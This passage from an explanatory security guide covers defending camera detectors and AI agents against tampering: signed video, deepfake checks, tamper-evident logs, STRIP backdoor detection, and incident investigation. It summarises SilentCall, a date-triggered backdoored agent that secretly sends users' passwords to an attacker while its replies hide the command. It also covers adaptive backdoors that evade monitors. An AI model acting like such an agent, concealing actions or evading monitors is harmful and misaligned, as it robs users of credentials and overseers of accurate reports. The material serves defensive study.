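All these figures are for a non-adaptive attacker, who can't read the width requests or rebuild the current frame before it is due. An attacker who can read the requests could prepare a version of the false image for each width and send the one that matches each request. Peri and Wool acknowledge this, and say that a cryptographically authenticated channel would be a more complete defence but more complex to install. Their method has the advantage that an owner can add it to existing cameras and software.

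Varying the width would help less at the gate. It could expose a replay of whole frames, though Peri and Wool tested only uncompressed video and the gate camera compresses its pictures. But it defends against patches by distorting an object that the attacker wants the detector to recognise. An intruder at the gate wants to avoid detection, and a slanted patch of road may hide a person as well as a straight one.

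### Checking a camera that the user owns

A bank can't put a camera that signs its video in every customer's phone, so it has to judge remotely whether the video comes from a real camera and shows a real face.

In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) look for signs of software that imitates a camera. During an identity check, the web page requests several changes to the camera's picture height and frame rate, including unusual values such as a height of 1,001 pixels. It records what the browser reports, what actually changes and how long each change takes. A physical camera has to adjust its hardware, and in one example four of six changes took a real camera more than 50 times as long as a virtual one.

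No single difference of this kind works on every phone and browser, so the researchers trained a model on the measurements. Their data came from 32,812 sessions, 2,812 of them attacks. The bank can choose how strict the model should be.

| Attacks that get through | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

If 1,000 of 100,000 applicants were attackers, the model at its most lenient setting would flag 900 of them, along with about 14,500 honest customers. That is too many customers to turn away, but the bank could send everyone flagged to a second check. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues also intend the model as one layer of defense among several.

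The figures may not carry over to other services. The data contained 225 attacks and only nine genuine sessions from Linux computers, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Linux. The method also doesn't cover attacks that overwrite the video after a real camera has delivered it, and an attacker with enough expertise could falsify the measurements.

#### Asking for unexpected gestures

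*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) examines the face instead of the camera. A live face swap can follow instructions that a prepared video can't, so the researchers use random gestures to make the swap harder. Turning the head or covering part of the face may produce visible errors that an existing deepfake detector can find.

Six volunteers recorded 36 sessions with their own faces and 72 with live face swaps from two tools, sent through a virtual camera. The detector's AUROC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures. Guessing would score 0.5.

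Head turns and combined gestures had the highest detection scores overall, while changes of expression brought no clear improvement. Covering the face with a hand made one face-swap tool harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still. This is probably because the tool was running a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, but the researchers didn't test it with the feature off. A bank that chose this gesture because it exposed older face swaps could be making its check worse.

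Attackers also took longer to complete the gestures, by a median of one second. Some of that delay comes from the face-swap software and the virtual camera, so faster equipment could shorten it. Response time alone gave an AUROC of 0.732, so it is useful only in combination with other evidence.

The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These results support the method but can't predict error rates for a bank, because they came from six people in one broad ethnic group and exclude sessions that timed out. Firc and colleagues recommend testing the gestures again as face-swap tools change.

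### Adding a second sensor

An independent sensor can show that a picture is false even when every signature is valid. A report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applies this to uranium enrichment plants, where inspectors count the cylinders going in and out. It recommends at least two cameras, in case one fails or something blocks its view. It also reports simulations in which radiation measurements could record the cylinders' movements, so someone who replaced the video would also have to falsify the radiation readings to match.

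The sensors have to be independent in practice. Two cameras connected to the same guardhouse computer protect against a broken lens, but an intruder with access to that computer can replace both pictures. A simple infrared motion sensor wired directly to the guard's desk would add more protection than a second camera on the same cable.

How the system combines its sensors matters just as much. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving each of two independent sensors, whether by hiding a real object or faking one.

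| Rule for reporting an object | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of faking an object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 36% |
| Both sensors must agree | 36% | 4% |

Peri and Wool argue that a second sensor doesn't stop their attack, because many driving systems respond to a high-confidence detection from a single sensor. This rule is sensible for avoiding missed pedestrians, but it means an attacker needs to fake a stop sign in only one camera. Requiring both sensors to agree would stop more false signs, but it would also let an attacker hide a pedestrian by preventing detection by just one sensor.

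The gate should use the first rule because its owner mainly fears a hidden intruder. The guard will then have to look into some disagreements between the sensors, such as when a fox sets off the motion sensor and the camera correctly detects nobody.

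## Monitoring the running system and finding the cause of an alarm

Signed frames and a second sensor won't prevent every failure. Eventually the gate's alarm will fail to sound when it should, or sound for no reason. Whoever investigates can find the cause only if the system was already keeping the right records where the intruder couldn't reach them.

### What to record and where to keep it

An intruder who controls the guardhouse computer can rewrite any log stored on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from eight other countries, therefore recommends collecting logs centrally. Blumira, a security firm that summarises the guidance, adds that only people who need to delete records should have permission to do so.

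A central store protects old records, but a compromised computer can still send it false new ones. The gate's records should therefore come from several devices, so that false records from one contradict those from the others.

| Record | Device that should supply it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frame number and capture time | Camera | Missing, repeated or late frames |
| Frame as it arrived, with its arrival time | Recorder on the network, outside the guardhouse computer | Changes made after the frame left the cable |
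| Result of the signature check | Whatever device checks the signature | Frames that didn't come from the camera |
| Exact pixels given to the model | Detector program | A moved crop or an altered frame |
| Hashes of the weights, settings and programs | Security chip | Swapped files |
| Boxes, scores and processing time | Detector program | A wrong answer, or an unusual load |
| Alarms received | Guard's desk | An alarm deleted on the way |
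| Updates, restarts and overrides | The person responsible | An innocent explanation |

The store should accept new entries but no changes to existing ones. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, anyone can later check that nobody has altered the sequence. An intruder who takes over the computer can then falsify new reports but not those already stored. The intruder could also stop the reports, so the store should raise an alarm when they stop arriving.

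The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend timestamping log records to the millisecond, using a trusted time source. At ten frames a second, two clocks that differ by half a second would put records five frames out of step. The directorate and its partners also warn that small devices may not be able to keep detailed logs, in which case the owner can record their network traffic instead.

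Some intrusions take up to 18 months to discover, according to the same guidance. If each frame's entry takes 500 bytes, the gate produces 432 megabytes of records a day, or about 240 gigabytes in 18 months, which fits on one disk. At 50 kilobytes each, the pictures would fill 1.3 terabytes a month, so the owner might keep all of them for a month and those around an alert for longer.

An international standard for AI logging is in the final steps before publication, according to ISO. The draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards, 2025), lists events that should trigger a log entry, including unusual inputs, suspected attacks and human intervention. It also covers monitoring the logging component itself. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links the standard to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

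### Attack signatures on small vehicles

Processing time and frame rate are easy to record, and some attacks change them. Nguyen and colleagues measured these changes, along with changes in steering, on a small robot car. In each run, the car drove normally for 5 seconds and under attack for 8 seconds. They ran each version of an attack ten times.

The tests covered five classes of attack: adversarial changes computed in one step, adversarial changes refined over ten steps, interception of frames or steering values, denial of service by delaying or dropping frames, and false lane lines projected onto the road. Steering deviation is the average distance between the steering value under attack and its mean in normal runs.

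| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Adversarial changes, one step | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Adversarial changes, ten steps | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Noise added to frames | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Frames replaced with synthetic ones | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Output tampering | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |
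| Frames dropped | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |

Output tampering changed the steering most, on average, and barely affected the computer. The ten-step adversarial attack was much easier to notice because it slowed everything down and roughly doubled memory use. Replacing frames changed the steering substantially but affected the frame rate no more than normal variation does.

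Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these signatures are distinct enough to identify the type of attack. The results support this for the ten-step attack and for denial of service, but less well for the others. The figure for output tampering has a standard deviation of 0.708, almost as large as the average, and the researchers don't mark it as statistically significant. Added noise and replaced frames took almost the same extra time. They didn't test whether a program could identify attacks in new runs.

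The car drove the same track each time, so its expected steering was known. On an ordinary road, a monitor would not have this baseline and would have to rely more on processing time and frame rate, which hardly reveal replaced frames.

The ten-step attack ran on the car's own processor, where each attacked frame needed about 23 times the computation of a normal one. An attacker who prepared the frames on another machine would avoid most of this load, and playing a recording takes very little computation. A normal processing time at the gate is therefore no evidence that the video is genuine. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test replay or any defences.

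### Checking each input for a trigger

A frame can carry a valid digital signature from the camera and still contain a backdoor trigger, so some monitors check the model's responses for evidence of a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early method, which blends each incoming picture with several others. A model usually gives a low-confidence answer for a stop sign blended with a speed-limit sign. If the incoming picture contains a trigger, the model tends to keep giving the attacker's answer with high confidence, whichever picture it is blended with.

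The monitor makes N blends and computes the model's average uncertainty:

H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ)

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for blend n. A blend adds 1 to the sum over blends if the model splits its probability evenly between two labels, and about 0.08 if it gives one label 99% and the other 1%. A low H is suspicious, and the defender can set the limit from clean pictures alone, for example at a level that 1% of them fall below.

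At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered pictures in the CIFAR-10 and German traffic-sign tests. In the handwritten-digit test, it missed 1.85% of the pictures with one of the two triggers. With ten blends, STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds per picture to the 4.6 milliseconds the model already took.

STRIP depends on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reliably catch triggers that work only on certain classes. They also trained a backdoor to give random answers on blended pictures, which removed the difference between triggered and clean inputs while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. However, the backdoor also made clean pictures score unusually high, which a defender could have noticed.

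Later papers found more weaknesses in STRIP and its successors. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can obscure the difference in uncertainty that STRIP relies on. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found both STRIP and TeCo ineffective on models that label every pixel of a picture. TeCo is a later check that compares a model's answers when the picture is damaged by blur, noise and other changes. Another successor, SCALE-UP, brightens the picture and checks whether the answer stays the same, but *TED++* (2025) points out that pixel values have a maximum, which limits how much the picture can be brightened.

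In September 2026, *When the World Lies* tested STRIP on backdoored models that control simulated robots. Its AUROC was 1.00 for a coloured patch but 0.72 for a pattern added to the pixel values. A version that needs less computation and examines the model's internal representation of the picture scored 1.00 on both. When the researchers trained a backdoor that stops working if its trigger is blended, the score fell to 0.49, no better than guessing. The trigger still hijacked 96% of the runs in which it appeared.

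At the gate, blending each frame with pictures of people might expose a trigger that stops the detector from finding anyone. This check would probably miss a T-shirt that hides only its wearer, because the detector would still find the other people in the blend. Ten blends per frame would also require 110 network runs a second on a small computer. A robot needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down, because it has to do something even when the monitor flags a frame.

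### Checking what an agent does

An agent has to act to cause harm, so the defender has a chance to inspect the action. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who releases an agent with a backdoor triggered by the date. Until 2026 the agent does what users ask. From then on it also issues a command that sends the user's passwords and keys to the attacker, while its reply describes only the legitimate work.

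The researchers built a version of the agent from each of two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on pairs of conversations that differed only in the year and the added command. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. None of the replies mentioned the command, whereas the original models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when given the same command and its result. In this training, the agents learned to leave the command out without being rewarded for it, because the example replies had been written before the command was added. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't make the attack more reliable.

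In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. A high share of poisoned examples makes a backdoor easier to find, because the backdoor is more likely to fire on ordinary requests too. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36.

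One monitor checks each command before it runs. A small classifier labels the command safe, suspicious or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
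| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as the judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The detection rates are less impressive than they look, because all 3,181 malicious commands in the test were the same command in different conversations. The test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch other commands. The smallest judge let two through after the classifier had flagged them. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for cloud storage, which made the theft look relevant.

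The delays, on the other hand, would probably be shorter in practice. Malicious commands made up almost a third of the test, and the classifier sent all of them to the judge. If all the commands were legitimate, it would send about 16% of them instead of 43%, and the average delay with the 2-billion-parameter judge would fall from 520 to about 200 milliseconds.

Pallakonda and colleagues found two other ways to detect the backdoor before deployment. When they sampled the model's answers with much more randomness than usual, it sometimes produced the malicious command without the trigger. Its weights also differed more from the base model's than they would have after clean fine-tuning. Standard safety benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor.

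The gate-pass agent needs a different monitor. Issuing passes is its ordinary work, so a classifier trained to recognise dangerous computer commands would not flag a pass for a burglar. A simple program that compares each pass with the list of expected deliveries would be more useful. It should run outside the agent and record each pass directly, because the agent's own report may omit it.

### How many alarms a person can handle

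A camera that sends 20 frames a second produces 1,728,000 frames a day. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,728 false alerts a day. At the 1% rate used in the STRIP tests, it would raise 17,280. The gate's camera runs at half that speed, but even the 0.1% rate would produce 864 false alerts a day, more than anyone at the site could investigate.

Requiring three alerts in a row leaves many more false alarms than it would if frames were independent, because a puddle that confuses the check in one frame is still there in the next. With independent frames, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give three in a row with probability 0.001³, or about once every 580 days at 20 frames a second. Suppose instead that after one false alert, the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The 1,728 false alerts a day then come in about 173 runs averaging ten frames each. About 81% of the runs last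 at least three frames, so the guard still gets about 140 alarms a day.

Different checks can share mistakes too. In the SilentCall tests, the two smaller judges, each working without the classifier, flagged 113 legitimate commands in common. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 32. The classifier's 1,116 false alarms came from only 544 distinct commands, so repetition inflated its count.

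Checks work better together when they fail for different reasons, as a picture check and a motion sensor do. The monitor should also report a run of alerts as one incident, so that the guard investigates a single cause, such as a puddle, only once. Failed signatures and mismatched hashes need an immediate response because they rarely occur by chance, although a lost network packet or a planned update can cause one. Statistical warnings can wait for a daily review unless other evidence supports them.

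### Finding the cause

Suppose the owner learns that someone walked through the gate at 02:14 and no alarm sounded. A guard should watch the gate during the investigation. The investigator should disconnect the guardhouse computer from the network and, if possible, copy its memory before switching it off, because switching it off would erase any altered weights or programs held only in memory.

The main test is to run the stored input through a verified copy of the model on a separate machine. A copy is verified if its weights, settings and program match the hashes of the version the installer approved, but it may still contain a backdoor that was already in that version. Small differences in the scores, such as 0.92 instead of 0.93, are normal because processors can round differently. A change from 0.93 to 0.02 needs an explanation.

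| Output of the verified copy | What the other records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the logged output | – | Altered model or host |
| Same, and correct | The guard's desk received something else | Output tampering after the log entry |
| Same, "nobody" | The stored picture doesn't match the real scene | Input substitution |
| Same, "nobody" | The stored picture is genuine and shows the intruder | Backdoor, adversarial example or ordinary error |

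If the outputs differ, the investigator should next compare the hash of the weights file on the guardhouse computer with the trusted hash. A mismatch suggests that someone swapped the file. If the file is intact, the memory copy may show altered weights or a changed program. If it shows neither, the intruder may have changed the result just before the computer logged it.

A compromised computer may also have logged a false input. It could run the detector on last night's video and store tonight's real frame, or do the reverse. The investigator should compare the stored input with the camera's own recording and the copy from the network recorder. If the camera's copy shows the intruder but the recorder's copy doesn't, someone changed the frames on the cable. If both show the intruder but the stored input doesn't, the change happened inside the computer. Cropping the recorder's copy again with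 the approved settings would show whether the crop had been moved.

When all three copies show an empty road, the camera itself may have received a false scene, or its software may be under the intruder's control. The only evidence that someone was there may then come from the motion sensor, a second camera or footprints in the mud.

#### Backdoor, adversarial example or ordinary error

The hardest case is when a genuine picture clearly shows the intruder but the detector outputs "nobody". The gate's detector misses 2% of people in ordinary conditions, so a single miss is weak evidence of an attack. The investigator can restage the scene, changing one thing at a time.

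| Test | Backdoor | Adversarial example | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people wear the same jacket on other days | Nearly always missed | Often missed, but may depend on angle and distance | Usually detected |
| The same person wears a plain jacket in the same spot | Detected | Detected | Often still missed |
| An unrelated detector examines the pictures | Usually detects the person | May also miss the person | Often misses the person too |
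| The installer retrains from clean weights without the suspect data | Person detected | May still be missed | Probably still missed |

These are the expected results, but real cases may be less tidy. Twenty frames of one person on one night count as little more than one test, because they share the same light and pose. It is better to photograph several people on several days, with and without the jacket. If the detector misses 38 of 40 people in the jacket and 1 of 40 without it, ordinary error is very unlikely to explain the difference.

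The training data may show whether the jacket is a trigger or an adversarial pattern. Dozens of pictures of people in that jacket labelled "nobody", all from the same worker, would be strong evidence of poisoning. There could still be a backdoor if no such pictures turn up, because poisoned pictures can look normal and some backdoors can be planted without them.

For an agent, the investigator should replay the whole stored conversation, including the date and the system's instructions, with the agent's tools disconnected from any real systems. Replaying a SilentCall conversation with the year changed to 2025 would usually make the problem disappear. This is a useful clue if the investigator changed the year deliberately, but misleading if the test machine changed it by default. The agent's answers can also vary by chance, so the investigator should run each version of the conversation many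 times.

### Responding to what the investigation finds

Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong one can waste weeks.

| Finding | Do now | Repair before relying on the system again |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model or host | Isolate the computer | Reinstall it from trusted copies, restore the approved weights, and replace every key and password it held |
| Output tampering | Isolate the computer and rely on the motion sensor | Clean the computer, sign the alarm messages and replace any keys it held |
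| False frames without valid signatures | Inspect the cable and network | Secure the link and reject unsigned frames |
| False frames with valid, current signatures | Stop trusting that camera | Replace its key and cancel the old one, then find out whether the intruder stole the key or controlled the camera |
| Backdoor | Stop using the detector | Retrain from clean weights without the suspect data, or change supplier |
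| Adversarial example | Add a guard or another kind of sensor | Test a more robust detector against the same pattern |
| Ordinary error | Have the guard check similar scenes | Add correctly labelled pictures of the conditions that caused it |

*When the World Lies* instead fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data. The model then steered a simulated robot arm to its goal in 81% of runs without the trigger but only 8% of runs with it. Fine-tuning had made the attacker's chosen movement less reliable, but anyone who showed the trigger could still make the arm fail.

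A vehicle needs to respond to an alarm before anyone knows its cause. Nguyen and colleagues propose limiting how far and how fast the steering can change, rejecting old frames and switching to a cautious controller when the input looks abnormal. These measures would limit the harm from several kinds of attack, though the researchers didn't test them.

If the detector or update server was the source of the problem, the owner should also warn other sites that use it. Those sites need to check their own systems even if their alarms seem to be working.
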